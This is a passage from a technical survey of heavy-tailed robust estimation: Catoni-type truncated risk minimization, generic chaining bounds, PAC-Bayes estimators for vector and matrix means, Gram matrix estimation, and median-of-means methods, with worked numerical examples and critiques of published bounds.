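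Brownlees and colleagues use generic chaining, a refinement by Michel Talagrand. It splits the class into finer and finer partitions, the k-th with at most 2^(2^k) pieces. Each predictor has a sum, over all k, of 2^(k/2) times the diameter of the piece that contains it in the k-th partition. The quantity gamma₂ is the smallest value that any sequence of partitions can achieve for the largest such sum in the class. Replacing 2^(k/2) with 2^k gives gamma₁. Up to constants, gamma₂ is at most the integral of sqrt(log N(u)), and gamma₁ is at most the integral of log N(u).

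The proof uses two distances between predictors because Bernstein's inequality involves both a variance and a range. D₂(h, g) is the square root of E[(ℓ(h) − ℓ(g))²], and D_max(h, g) is the largest difference between the two losses at any possible data point. The slope of the widest psi never exceeds 1, so truncation cannot enlarge the difference between two losses, and D₂ and D_max also bound the differences between truncated losses.

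### The theorem of Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi

With probability at least 1 − 3 delta,

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ 6 × (v/s + 2s log(1/delta)/n) + L log(2/delta) × (gamma₂(D₂)/sqrt(n) + gamma₁(D_max)/n),

provided the right side is at most s. L is a numerical constant.

The proof avoids following C(h) for every h. It fixes one level theta₀, slightly above R(h*), and evaluates there the function whose root is C(h):

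r_h(theta₀) = (s/n) × sum over i of psi((ℓᵢ(h) − theta₀)/s).

Catoni's bound for the single predictor h* gives C(h*) ≤ theta₀ with high probability. Since ĥ minimises C, C(ĥ) ≤ theta₀ as well, and because psi is increasing, r_ĥ(theta₀) ≤ 0. Chaining shows that r_h(theta₀) is close to its expectation for all h at once, measured relative to h*. The expectation for ĥ is therefore small, and the lower half of the logarithmic envelope then gives an upper bound on R(ĥ).

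With the best choice of s, the first part of the bound is 12 × sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n). For n = 1,000, v = 1 and delta = 0.01, this is already 1.15, more than a standard deviation of the loss. The constant in the chaining step can be as large as 384 log 2, about 266. The theorem establishes a rate of 1/sqrt(n), but the bound's numerical value is of little use at ordinary sample sizes.

A more basic difficulty is that gamma₁(D_max) is finite only if the losses of any two predictors never differ by more than a fixed amount, and in that case minimizing the ordinary average works too. Minimizing the average of ℓ(h) is the same as minimizing the average of ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*), and these differences are bounded however heavy the tail of ℓ(h*) is. They satisfy the same Bernstein inequality, so chaining bounds the excess risk of the ordinary minimizer by the second part of the formula alone. A huge loss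 that all predictors share distorts the estimated risk but does not change their ranking, so Brownlees and colleagues' claim that no such bound can hold for ordinary averages is right for the estimated risk but not for the minimizer's excess risk.

Brownlees and colleagues mainly apply their theorem to the absolute loss |Y − h(X)|. By the triangle inequality, the losses of two predictors h and g differ by at most |h(X) − g(X)|, whatever Y is. The theorem then requires bounded predictions and a known bound on E[Y²]. Their other application is *k-means clustering*, which chooses k centres to represent a cloud of points. The loss is the distance from a point to the nearest centre. If all centres lie within rho of the origin, the losses for two sets of centres never differ by more than 2 rho. They obtain a rate of 1/sqrt(n) assuming only a finite second moment. In both applications, minimising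 the ordinary average over the same restricted class also achieves that rate.

### Squared loss

With the squared loss, the difference between two losses grows with |Y|, so D_max is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Brownlees and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which replaces D_max with the root-mean-square difference of the losses on the sample. This second theorem requires bounded predictions and a finite fourth moment of Y, whereas Audibert and Catoni needed only a conditional second moment.

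The distance on the sample depends on the ordinary average of the Yᵢ², and the proof controls that average by Chebyshev's inequality. If E[Y⁴] ≤ q, this puts the factor

sqrt(Delta² + E[Y²] + sqrt(8q/(n × delta)))

into the bound, where Delta is the largest difference between two predictions. (The published corollary omits the inner square root.) With q = 1 and n = 1,000, the inner root is 0.9 at delta = 0.01 and 89 at delta = 10⁻⁶. The guarantee for squared loss therefore deteriorates like a power of 1/delta, which is the behaviour that Catoni's estimator was meant to cure.

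The method does well in simulations by Brownlees and colleagues. They fitted a linear model with five correlated Gaussian inputs and, in a second experiment, four cluster centres in the plane, with 1,000 repetitions of each. The noise had a Pareto distribution, which has finite moments only of orders below its tail parameter. The table shows the average excess risk with ordinary averages divided by that with Catoni's estimate, for n = 500.

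| Tail parameter | Regression | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 3.01 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4.01 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Both experiments measured squared errors, which have finite variance only if the tail parameter exceeds 4. The theory therefore does not cover the large gains in the first two rows, and where it does apply, the gain is at most 20 percent.

Li and Wang (2022), in *On Catoni's M-Estimation*, try to simplify the bound by using one distance instead of two. They bound the probability that some estimate in the class misses its target by at least n² × eps. One of their conditions forces eps to be at least of order 1/sqrt(n), so the smallest error they can exclude is of order n^1.5. For n = 1,000 that is a constant times about 32,000, and it grows with n, so the theorem as stated gives no useful control of the excess risk.

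### Averaging the truncated losses

The alternative to solving for C(h) is to minimize the plain truncated risk. Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions*, do this for linear regression with the absolute loss. They choose the weights w that minimize

T(w) = (s/n) × sum over i of psi(|yᵢ − xᵢ·w|/s).

The assumptions are that w ranges over a bounded set, that the squared length of the input has a finite mean, and that E[(y − x·w)²] is at most some constant M for all w in the set. Inputs and outputs may both be heavy-tailed. The proof uses one net and Catoni's two exponential inequalities and is short enough to give in full.

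Let w* be the best weight vector and ŵ the minimizer of T. Because w* does not depend on the data, the upper bound for the averaged estimator gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

T(w*) ≤ R(w*) + M/(2s) + s log(1/delta)/n.

For ŵ, take a net of N weight vectors at resolution u, and let w′ be the member closest to ŵ. Then |y − x·ŵ| is at least Z = |y − x·w′| − u‖x‖. Since psi is non-decreasing, T(ŵ) is at least the truncated average of Z. The mean of Z is R(w′) − u E‖x‖, and its second moment is at most 2M + 2u² E‖x‖². The lower bound for the averaged estimator, with a union bound over the net, yields

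T(ŵ) ≥ R(w′) − u E‖x‖ − (M + u² E‖x‖²)/s − s log(N/delta)/n.

Finally R(ŵ) ≤ R(w′) + u E‖x‖ and T(ŵ) ≤ T(w*). Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − 2 delta,

R(ŵ) − R(w*) ≤ 3M/(2s) + s log(N/delta²)/n + 2u E‖x‖ + u² E‖x‖²/s.

For d weights in a ball of radius B and u = 1/n, log N is at most d log(6nB) and the last two terms are negligible, so the best s gives a rate of sqrt(d log(n)/n). With d = 10, n = 10,000, M = B = 1 and delta = 0.01, the bound is 0.27. For the same n and delta, with v = 1, the first part of the chaining bound is already 0.36, and that part doesn't depend on the class. The cruder argument therefore gives the smaller bound in this example, although its rate has an extra factor of log n.

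Zhang and Zhou also show when truncation is unnecessary. If no input is longer than D, the ordinary minimizer has an excess risk of at most

(4BD/sqrt(n)) × (1 + sqrt(log(1/delta)/2))

with probability at least 1 − delta, with no assumption about the outputs at all. For B = D = 1 and the same n and delta this is 0.10. The reason is again that the loss differences are bounded. With heavy-tailed inputs they are not, and that is the case in which the truncated objective adds something.

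| Result | Loss | Predictions or inputs | Output | Growth with 1/delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownlees and colleagues | absolute | bounded | finite second moment | log |
| Brownlees and colleagues | squared | bounded | finite fourth moment | power |
| Zhang and Zhou, truncated | absolute | finite second moment | finite second moment | sqrt(log) |
| Zhang and Zhou, ordinary average | absolute | bounded | any | sqrt(log) |

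As when estimating a single mean, the error of C(h) depends on the variance of the loss, while the error of the plain truncated average depends on the raw second moment. For Gaussian prediction errors, the second moment is 2.75 times the variance with the absolute loss and 1.5 times with the squared loss. When the tails are very heavy, which is when truncation is most useful, the ratio is close to 1 and centring makes little difference.

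### What truncation does to the optimisation problem

An average of convex losses is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, but truncation destroys this convexity. Suppose six observations equal 0 and four equal 100, and we estimate a single number under the absolute loss with s = 10 and the polynomial psi. The truncated risk has its correct minimum of 3.8 at 0 and a false minimum of 5.7 at 100. Between about 14 and 86 it is constant at 9.4, so a gradient method that starts at 50 stays there. The plateau disappears once s exceeds about 35, but the false minimum remains until s is about 122. The widest psi never becomes flat, but it can still create false minima.

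Zhang and Zhou point out that each term of their objective is *quasi-convex*, meaning that it never rises and then falls along a line, but a sum of such terms need not be quasi-convex. They suggest normalized gradient descent and leave designing an efficient algorithm to later work.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one randomly chosen data point at a time, in *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD*. Under smoothness conditions, SGD reaches a point where the gradient of the truncated risk has length about eps after on the order of 1/eps⁴ steps, so reducing eps tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. They prove a similar result for convex losses with kinks, such as the absolute loss. But a small gradient does not imply a small risk, since the gradient is also zero on a plateau where the risk is high.

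For linear regression with squared loss, Xu and colleagues also bound the distance between such a point and the true weights. They use the function s × log(1 + x/s), which lies below Catoni's envelope for small x, so Catoni's bounds don't cover it. Their result requires light-tailed inputs, noise that is independent of the inputs and rarely large relative to sqrt(s), and a point already within a given distance of the true weights. The error is then of order sqrt(s × d log(d)/n), plus smaller terms. Within the permitted range, a smaller s gives a smaller error. A fixed s does not bias the slopes in this model if the inputs have mean zero, but it can bias an intercept when the noise is asymmetric.

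In experiments by Xu and colleagues, truncation lowered the mean squared test error of a linear model from 66.4 to 23.9 on a housing data set with 506 observations. It also reduced the test error of five-layer networks trained to forecast an online retailer's weekly sales, by 3 to 64 percent across all 16 comparisons. They chose s by cross-validation and measured the errors with ordinary averages over test sets of about 400 to 2,800 records. With heavy-tailed errors, a few records can dominate such an average, so the size of the gains is uncertain even though their direction is consistent.

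### Following the gradient of Catoni's estimate

Xu and colleagues regarded the root-finding design as impractical because each evaluation of C(h) requires solving an equation. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, show that its gradient is nevertheless simple. (Their theory also covers losses with infinite variance.) Let the weights w describe the predictor, and differentiate the equation that defines C(w):

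sum over i of psi′((ℓᵢ(w) − C(w))/s) × (∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇C(w)) = 0.

Solving for the gradient gives

∇C(w) = sum over i of aᵢ × ∇ℓᵢ(w),

where aᵢ is proportional to psi′((ℓᵢ(w) − C(w))/s) and the aᵢ sum to 1. The gradient is a weighted average of the ordinary gradients, with little weight on data points whose loss is far from the estimated risk. The gradient of the plain truncated risk has almost the same form, with psi′(ℓᵢ(w)/s)/n in place of aᵢ. So the two designs lead to similar algorithms, except that one measures losses from zero and the other from the current risk estimate.

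Each step of this *risk-based* method solves one equation for C(w). A faster version instead updates the previous estimate of the risk after each step by adding the weighted average change in the losses. In tests with small neural networks, this version took 1.28 to 1.34 times as long as ordinary gradient descent. Fang and colleagues prove that it reaches a point with a small gradient, though again not necessarily a small risk.

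The main alternative is *robust gradient descent*, which applies Catoni's estimator to each coordinate of the gradient instead of to the losses. With d weights, it solves d equations per step. If the risk is strongly convex, the weights approach the optimum at a geometric rate until the error in the estimated gradient limits further progress. For the squared loss, this method requires fewer finite moments of Y, because the gradient grows only like Y while the loss grows like Y².

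Fang and colleagues compared six methods on linear regression with 2,000 observations, between 2 and 32 weights and symmetric Pareto noise, averaging over 50 repetitions. Two methods were risk-based, one with the widest psi and one with the narrowest, and two used robust gradients with the same two functions. The fifth used the ordinary average gradient, and the sixth set every gradient coordinate above a threshold to zero before averaging. The paper reports the errors only in plots, whose scale runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 with the lightest noise and from about 1 to a million with the heaviest. The risk-based methods did best with the heaviest noise. Zeroing large gradient coordinates performed about as well as robust gradient descent, and the narrowest psi was more robust than the widest.

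Fang and colleagues conclude from these results that estimation based directly on truncated data may be unsatisfactory. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the method that did worse discards large gradients outright, and none of the six methods minimizes the average of psi(loss/s), which is what Zhang and Zhou propose. The noise is also symmetric, so truncation cannot bias the fitted weights, and the comparison therefore leaves out the main drawback of heavy truncation.

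The neural network experiments in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* include a truncated loss, the smaller of the loss and a threshold B. The 2023 version set B and s by a fixed rule and reported that the risk-based method could achieve the lowest prediction error. The later version tuned both over a grid of eight values and described that method's errors only as good. Some of the apparent difference between the designs may therefore have been a difference in scale.

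### Truncating gradients instead

Several recent papers keep the ordinary risk as the objective and truncate only the gradients. In one test, *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods for nonconvex stochastic* (2026) adds symmetric, heavy-tailed Student-t noise to the gradients of a simple problem. The noise has a finite third moment but no finite fourth moment. A cutoff of 0.05, half the scale of the noise, reduced the 95 percent quantile of the error more than a hundredfold, while a cutoff of 0.5 left most of the fluctuations. Because the noise is symmetric, the test does not show the bias that a tight cutoff can cause, as in the regression experiment of Fang and colleagues.

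*Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) shows that convergence is possible without truncation when gradients are heavy-tailed. It establishes the optimal convergence rate for non-convex problems without clipping any gradients. This rate describes how fast the optimiser finds a point with a small gradient. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies how well the resulting predictor does on new data, which is a separate question.

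## PAC-Bayes as a proof tool for means of vectors and matrices (2016–2018)

Robust gradient descent estimates a gradient one coordinate at a time. A gradient is the mean of a random vector, and Catoni and Giulini get a better guarantee by estimating that mean as a whole. Their proof uses the PAC-Bayes inequality with a direction as the parameter theta.

### Every direction at once

Let X be a random vector with d coordinates and mean m, and let m̂ be an estimate of m. The length of the error m̂ − m is the largest value of theta·(m̂ − m) over all unit vectors theta, so bounding the length means bounding theta·(m̂ − m) in every direction at once. Two numbers describe how far X spreads. T is the total second moment E‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the length of X, and v is the largest value of E[(theta·X)²] over all unit vectors theta. Known upper bounds can replace either number. T is the sum of the second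 moments along d perpendicular directions, so it lies between v and d × v.

The running example has T = 100, v = 1, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.001. A vector of 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has these values of T and v. A vector with a million coordinates can have them too, if most of its coordinates barely vary.

For Gaussian data with mean zero, Lugosi and Mendelson show that the ordinary average misses m by at most

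sqrt(T/n) + sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n)

with probability at least 1 − delta. In the example this is 0.137. The confidence level affects only the second term, which contains v and not the much larger T. They call an estimator of a vector sub-Gaussian if it achieves a bound of this form, up to constants, for every distribution with a finite covariance matrix.

We can apply the single-variable tools in two ways, but neither achieves this. The first is to apply Catoni's averaged estimator to each coordinate and use a union bound over the d coordinates. The length of the error is then at most sqrt(2T log(2d/delta)/n), which is 0.49 for d = 100. The dimension hardly matters here, but log(1/delta) now multiplies T. The second is to estimate theta·m for every theta in a net. About 5^d unit vectors are enough to come within 1/2 of every direction, so the union bound adds d log 5 to log(1/delta). For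 d = 100, this adds 161 to 6.9. The error in each direction of the net is then 0.18, and for d = 1,000,000 it is 18. This method keeps v in front of the logarithm, but the d log 5 term counts all d dimensions, even those in which X barely varies.

### A Gaussian cloud around each direction

Catoni and Giulini replace the single direction theta by a cloud of directions. Let rho_theta be the Gaussian distribution centred at theta with covariance matrix I/beta, where I is the identity matrix and beta is a positive number. Their estimate of theta·m averages the polynomial psi over the cloud as well as over the data:

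E(theta) = (s/n) × sum over i of ∫ psi(theta′·Xᵢ/s) drho_theta(theta′).

The cloud is the posterior in the PAC-Bayes inequality, and the prior is the same cloud centred at the origin. The KL divergence between them is beta/2 for every unit vector theta, whatever the dimension, and it replaces the logarithm of the number of directions. In the example the best beta is 37, so the divergence is 18.6, whereas the logarithm was 161.

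Increasing beta concentrates theta′ more tightly around theta but increases the KL divergence term in the bound. For a fixed data point x, the product theta′·x is Gaussian with mean theta·x and standard deviation ‖x‖/sqrt(beta). Randomizing theta therefore leaves the mean of the product unchanged and adds ‖x‖²/beta to its second moment. The added term averages T/beta over the data, which is where T enters the bound.

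### The derivation

We apply the general PAC-Bayes inequality to f(theta′, X) = psi(theta′·X/s), which is bounded, and multiply by s. With probability at least 1 − delta, for all unit vectors theta at once,

E(theta) ≤ s × ∫ log E[exp(psi(theta′·X/s))] drho_theta(theta′) + s(beta/2 + log(1/delta))/n.

The logarithmic envelope bounds the logarithm inside the integral by E[theta′·X]/s + E[(theta′·X)²]/(2s²). Averaged over the cloud, E[theta′·X] becomes theta·m, and E[(theta′·X)²] becomes E[(theta·X)²] + E‖X‖²/beta, which is at most v + T/beta. Hence

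E(theta) ≤ theta·m + (v + T/beta)/(2s) + s(beta + 2 log(1/delta))/(2n).

Now take s = sqrt(nv/(2 log(1/delta))) and beta = sqrt(nT)/s = sqrt(2T log(1/delta)/v). The four error terms form two equal pairs:

- v/(2s) and s log(1/delta)/n are each half of sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n).
- T/(2s × beta) and s × beta/(2n) are each half of sqrt(T/n).

So E(theta) exceeds theta·m by at most sqrt(T/n) + sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n). No other choice of s and beta makes this bound smaller.

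For the other side, note that psi is odd, so E(−theta) = −E(theta). The inequality already covers −theta, and applying it there bounds E(theta) from below without any further loss of probability. With probability at least 1 − delta, the estimate is therefore within

b = sqrt(T/n) + sqrt(2v log(1/delta)/n)

of theta·m in every direction. This is the Gaussian benchmark with the same constants, although X needs only a finite second moment. In the example, b is 0.100 + 0.037 = 0.137, and s is 27. Lowering delta to 10⁻⁶ raises b only to 0.153.

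The integral over the cloud looks expensive, but theta′·Xᵢ is a single Gaussian variable and psi is a polynomial with flat ends, so Catoni and Giulini can write it in terms of the normal distribution function. For data points that are not too long, each term is close to

(theta·Xᵢ) × (1 − ‖Xᵢ‖²/(2 beta × s²)) − (theta·Xᵢ)³/(6s²).

The last part is the usual effect of psi on a large projection. The factor before it shrinks long vectors in every direction, even those in which their projection is small. In the example, this factor shrinks a vector of length 10 by 0.2 percent and one of length 50 by about 5 percent.

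### From directions to one vector

The numbers E(theta) are not the projections of a single vector, because psi is not linear. Catoni and Giulini therefore take any vector m̂ that satisfies |E(theta) − theta·m̂| ≤ b in every direction. When the bound above holds, m satisfies this condition, so such a vector exists. Both theta·m̂ and theta·m are then within b of E(theta) in every direction, so ‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ 2b, which is 0.274 in the example.

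A more careful choice of m̂ reduces the factor of two to sqrt(3). The vectors that satisfy the condition form a convex set whose diameter D is at most 2b. Let m̂ be the midpoint of the two points of the set that are farthest apart. The true mean is within D of both points, so by the parallelogram law it is within sqrt(D² − D²/4) of their midpoint. That is at most sqrt(3) × b, or 0.238.

As with a single variable, T and v are raw moments, so they grow with the distance of m from the origin. If the covariance in the example stays the same but m has length 10, T is 200, v is 101 and b rises from 0.137 to 0.515. Sample splitting, with 3,000 observations for the centre, lowers b to 0.216 but adds a second delta to the failure probability.

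The method also assumes that T and v are known. Catoni and Giulini remove this assumption with a different function, psi(t) = t − t²/2 for t between 0 and 1 and 1/2 for larger t, which they apply separately to the positive and negative parts of theta′·X. Because exp(psi(t)) is at most 1 + t, the upper bound on each estimate contains no second moment. One can therefore subtract the known PAC-Bayes penalty, compute the estimate at many scales and keep the largest value. In the example, if the starting guess for the scale parameter sigma² is wrong by a factor of a million, the final error bound is 0.87 instead of 0.274 and holds with probability at least 1 − 2 delta.

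### Matrices

For a random matrix M with p rows and q columns, the usual measure of error is the *operator norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For M, it equals the maximum of xi·(M theta) over unit vectors xi and theta. The bound above also applies to M treated as a vector of pq numbers, but it then controls the error in far more directions than the ones given by these pairs.

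Catoni and Giulini put one Gaussian cloud around xi and another around theta, with parameters beta and gamma. The KL divergence is (beta + gamma)/2, and the same derivation bounds the error for every pair by

sqrt((v + t/beta + u/gamma + T/(beta × gamma)) × (beta + gamma + 2 log(1/delta))/n).

Here v is the largest second moment of xi·(M theta), t and u are the largest values of E‖M theta‖² and E‖Mᵀxi‖², and T is the expected sum of the squared entries. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then v = 1, t = p, u = q and T = pq, and Catoni and Giulini set beta = gamma = 2(p + q). For a 100 × 100 matrix, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.001, the bound is 0.36, compared with 1.04 when treating the matrix as a vector. Extracting one matrix from the estimates doubles both bounds.

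Stanislav Minsker had already extended Catoni's estimator to matrices in 2016. His explicit, easily computed estimator applies psi to the eigenvalues of each symmetric matrix and averages the results. According to Catoni and Giulini, its error bound multiplies log(1/delta) by a complexity term, whereas theirs multiplies it only by the directional second moment v. The difference matters at high confidence, because when delta falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, an error proportional to sqrt(complexity × log(1/delta)) grows by 41 percent, while the two-cloud bound in the 100 × 100 example grows by less than 1 percent. But the two-cloud estimator is much harder to use, because its second integral has no complete formula and needs random sampling, and one must then find a matrix that fits the estimates for every pair of directions.

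### The Gram matrix

The *Gram matrix* G = E[XXᵀ] gives the second moment of X in every direction theta, because theta·(G theta) = E[(theta·X)²]. Principal component analysis and least squares depend on it. It is harder to estimate than a mean because squaring the data makes their tails heavier.

In work first released in 2016, Catoni (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Gram Matrix and Least Squares Regression*, estimates the second moment in each direction with a root-finding estimator. For a given theta he solves

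sum over i of psi(((theta·Xᵢ)²/r − 1)/s) = 0

for r. Dividing by r makes the error relative, so directions with little variation get the same percentage accuracy as the others. He assumes that the kurtosis of theta·X is at most a known constant kappa in every direction. The relative error is then of order sqrt(kappa × (d + log(1/eps))/n), and the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix have relative errors of the same order.

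All the constants are explicit but large. For kappa = 3 (the Gaussian value), d = 10 and eps = 0.01, the theorem requires about 16,500 observations. With 100,000 observations, it guarantees a relative error of at most 30 percent in every direction.

Catoni and Giulini drop the kurtosis condition and assume only a known bound on E‖X‖⁴. Their estimate of each second moment has a closed formula and, with high probability, never exceeds the true value. For Gaussian data with G = I and the same d, n and confidence, their error bound is 0.13. The bound does not contain d, but it limits the absolute error, so it is of little use for a direction whose second moment is below 0.13.

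Under the conditions of Catoni's theorem, the ordinary Gram matrix, which is the average of the matrices XᵢXᵢᵀ, can overshoot his robust estimate by a large amount, but it falls short by only a negligible amount in any direction (less than 0.01 percent in the example). This is the same asymmetry as for non-negative losses, because squares are never negative.

### Least squares from estimated moments

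For a linear predictor with weights theta, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − theta·X)²] = E[Y²] − 2 theta·V + theta·(G theta), where V = E[YX].

E[Y²] does not depend on theta, so it is enough to estimate the vector V and the matrix G. Catoni and Giulini plug in their robust estimates and minimise the resulting quadratic function. Unlike a truncated risk, this function is convex as long as the estimate of G has no negative eigenvalues.

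Suppose the estimate of G is off by at most e in operator norm, the estimate of V is off by at most g in length, and the weight vector theta has length at most B. Then the estimated risk differs from the true risk by at most B²e + 2Bg for every such theta, so the excess risk of the minimiser is at most twice that. If E‖X‖⁴ and E[Y²‖X‖²] are finite, e and g are of order 1/sqrt(n) and do not depend on d, so the same is true of the bound on the excess risk.

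Audibert and Catoni's bound shrinks faster, like d/n. Catoni and Giulini think their own bound is slower because it is dimension-free and holds under such weak assumptions. To match the 1/n, they choose the shortest of all the weight vectors that are compatible with the errors e and g. The excess risk is then at most 4(e‖theta*‖ + g)²/sigma, where theta* is the best weight vector and sigma is the smallest eigenvalue of G. This bound shrinks like 1/n because e and g are squared. It becomes useless if some combination of the inputs hardly varies, because sigma is then close to zero.

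### Catoni's simulation

Catoni tested the idea on a regression problem with an intercept and one input. The input was Gaussian with standard deviation 10, and the output was the input plus 1 plus noise. The noise was standard Gaussian with probability 0.9 and had standard deviation 30 with probability 0.1. Over 500 trials of 100 observations each, the mean excess risk was about 1.7 for ordinary least squares and under 1.1 for the robust estimator.

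The figure for least squares is close to what standard theory predicts. The noise variance is 90.9, so estimating two weights from 100 observations should give an excess risk of about 2 × 90.9/100, or 1.8. The robust estimator's gain therefore does not come from a few samples on which least squares does very badly. As in Catoni's earlier experiments, the noise is a mixture of Gaussians, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

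The theorems do not cover the algorithm in this test. It starts from the ordinary Gram matrix of inputs and output together, rotates the data to the eigenvectors of that matrix, and re-estimates each entry with the one-dimensional estimator, using

E[AB] = (E[(A + B)²] − E[(A − B)²])/4.

It then repeats the procedure with the new eigenvectors. The truncation scale comes from the sample variance rather than from a known bound. The estimator that has a guarantee would have to check a fine net of directions.

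### Median of means for vectors

The median of means does not require T or v, but when the block averages are vectors they have no single natural median. Lugosi and Mendelson review several choices:

- Taking the median of each coordinate separately is easy, but the bound then contains T log(d/delta).
- The centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the block averages removes d, but log(1/delta) still multiplies T. Minsker, and independently Hsu and Sabato, proved a similar bound for the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. It is the solution of a convex problem, so it is efficient to compute.
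- In their own *tournament*, one point beats another if it is closer to most of the block averages. The estimator is the point for which all the points that match or beat it lie as close as possible. This achieves a truly sub-Gaussian bound, with v in front of log(1/delta), for any distribution with a finite covariance matrix.

The table gives the resulting bounds on ‖m̂ − m‖ for T = 100, v = 1, d = 100, n = 10,000 and a mean of zero.

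| Estimator | delta = 10⁻³ | delta = 10⁻⁶ | Needs known moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data, ordinary average | 0.14 | 0.15 | no |
| Catoni and Giulini | 0.27 | 0.31 | yes |
| Catoni's estimator, each coordinate | 0.49 | 0.62 | yes |
| median of means, each coordinate | 1.9 | 2.4 | no |
| median of means, smallest ball | 3.0 | 4.2 | no |
| tournament | 96 | 96 | no |

The tournament estimator's bound has the best form but by far the largest value, because it is the larger of 960 × sqrt(T/n) and 240 × sqrt(v log(2/delta)/n). Bringing it down to 0.27 would take over a billion observations. Lugosi and Mendelson chose these constants to keep the proof easy to follow, so the table compares the estimators' guarantees, not their actual errors.

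The tournament as they define it is also probably intractable to compute. They report in their 2019 survey that Hopkins found a polynomial-time relaxation that keeps the sub-Gaussian guarantee, and that Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett soon made it faster.

Catoni and Giulini's very simple alternative shrinks every data point whose norm exceeds a threshold down to that threshold, then averages. If only the second moment is finite, the known bound for this estimator multiplies T by log(1/delta). If E‖X‖^p is finite for some p above 2, the bound is sub-Gaussian apart from a term that shrinks faster with n. This is the most practical estimator with such a near-sub-Gaussian guarantee when the data have many coordinates and slightly more than two finite moments.

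### The cloud without the truncation

Later authors kept the Gaussian distribution in the proof but removed it from the estimator. Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sums of Independent Matrices and Simple Tensors*, studies the ordinary average of random matrices whose entries have exponential moments, so he doesn't need truncation. His Gaussians have the shape of the mean matrix Sigma instead of being round. This replaces the dimension in the bound with the *effective rank*, the trace of Sigma divided by its largest eigenvalue. Earlier proofs of such bounds relied on generic chaining, which makes explicit constants hard to obtain, while Zhivotovskiy's proof takes about a page and gives a constant of 20.

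He also shows that one can truncate theta·Xᵢ directly, without averaging over the cloud, so there is no integral to compute. A convexity argument bounds psi of an average over the cloud by an average of logarithms over the cloud, and the PAC-Bayes inequality applies to the latter. The error is still of order sqrt((T + v log(1/delta))/n) in every direction, but with an unspecified constant.

Nakakita, Alquier and Imaizumi (2022), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sum of Dependent Matrices and Operators with Heavy-Tailed Distribution*, extend the argument to dependent observations, such as time series. They allow heavy tails but keep the ordinary average as the estimator, and truncate eigenvalues at a level tau only inside the proof. Their bound grows in proportion to tau, and its failure probability increases by up to n times the chance that a single matrix exceeds tau. If that chance is tau⁻⁴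 and n = 10,000, keeping the extra failure probability at 10⁻³ requires tau = 56, and 10⁻⁶ requires tau = 316. The bound therefore worsens like a power of 1/delta, where delta is the allowed failure probability, as one would expect when the average still includes every extreme observation.

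## PAC-Bayes bounds for predictors scored by truncated loss (2019–2026)

Catoni and Giulini's posteriors over directions exist only inside their proofs. Holland goes back to posteriors over predictors. He assumes non-negative losses and scores each predictor h by its truncated risk,

T(h) = (s/n) × sum over i of psi(ℓᵢ(h)/s),

with Catoni and Giulini's polynomial psi. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy-tailed losses had kept the ordinary average, and they grew like a power of 1/delta. Holland wanted log(1/delta) instead, which we again write as L.

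The running example has n = 10,000 observations, second moments of at most M2 = 4, a posterior with KL(rho, nu) = 50, and delta = 0.01.

### A countable class

Holland starts from an early theorem by David McAllester, which is a union bound with unequal shares. Suppose the class is countable and the prior gives predictor h the weight nu(h). If the estimate for h fails with probability at most nu(h) × delta, the probability that any estimate fails is at most delta, because the weights sum to 1. Combining this with the bound for the averaged estimator gives, for all h at once,

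R(h) ≤ T(h) + sqrt(2 m2(h) × (log(1/nu(h)) + L)/n),

where m2(h) is the second moment of the loss of h. The number log(1/nu(h)) is the KL divergence of a posterior that puts all its mass on h.

Holland's statement of the theorem sets s² = n × m2(h)/(2L), but the bound requires the scale to include the prior weight too, so 2L should be 2(log(1/nu(h)) + L). Predictors with little prior weight then get more truncation. With m2(h) = 4 and log(1/nu(h)) = 50, the added term is 0.21 at the corrected scale and 0.39 at Holland's. Holland also suggests estimating the unknown m2(h) from the sample, which the theorem does not cover.

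### Holland's theorem for any class

For an uncountable class, Holland uses a single scale, s² = n × M2/(2L), where M2 bounds the second moment of every predictor's loss. He also assumes a common bound M3 on the third moments. With probability at least 1 − delta, for all posteriors rho,

∫ R drho ≤ ∫ T drho + (KL(rho, nu) + log(sqrt(8π × M2)/delta) + M2 + nu_n* − 1)/sqrt(n) + O(1/n).

The third moment appears only in the remainder, which is usually negligible. The bound also requires that delta be at most 0.89 and that no risk exceed sqrt(n × M2/(4L)), but neither condition is restrictive. The second holds whenever n is at least 4L (19 in the example), because a mean can't exceed the square root of the second moment.

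If we set nu_n* to 1, the added term in the example is 0.61. It is so large partly because the formula adds M2, which is measured in squared units of loss, to the KL divergence, which has no unit. The bound therefore depends on the unit used to measure losses. If the losses are in dollars and we convert them to cents, M2 becomes 40,000 and the added term becomes 401 cents, or about 4 dollars, for the same data.

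The posterior that minimizes the bound, which Holland calls the robust optimal Gibbs posterior, has density proportional to exp(−sqrt(n) × T(h)). His formula for its guarantee contains log ∫ exp(sqrt(n) × T) dnu, but the calculation gives −log ∫ exp(−sqrt(n) × T) dnu. Jensen's inequality shows that Holland's version is still valid, but it can be much larger because it depends mostly on the worst predictors under the prior, while the posterior concentrates on the best ones. If half the prior mass has a truncated risk of 1 and the other half 2, then at n = 10,000 the corrected expression divided by sqrt(n) is 1.007, and Holland's is 1.993.

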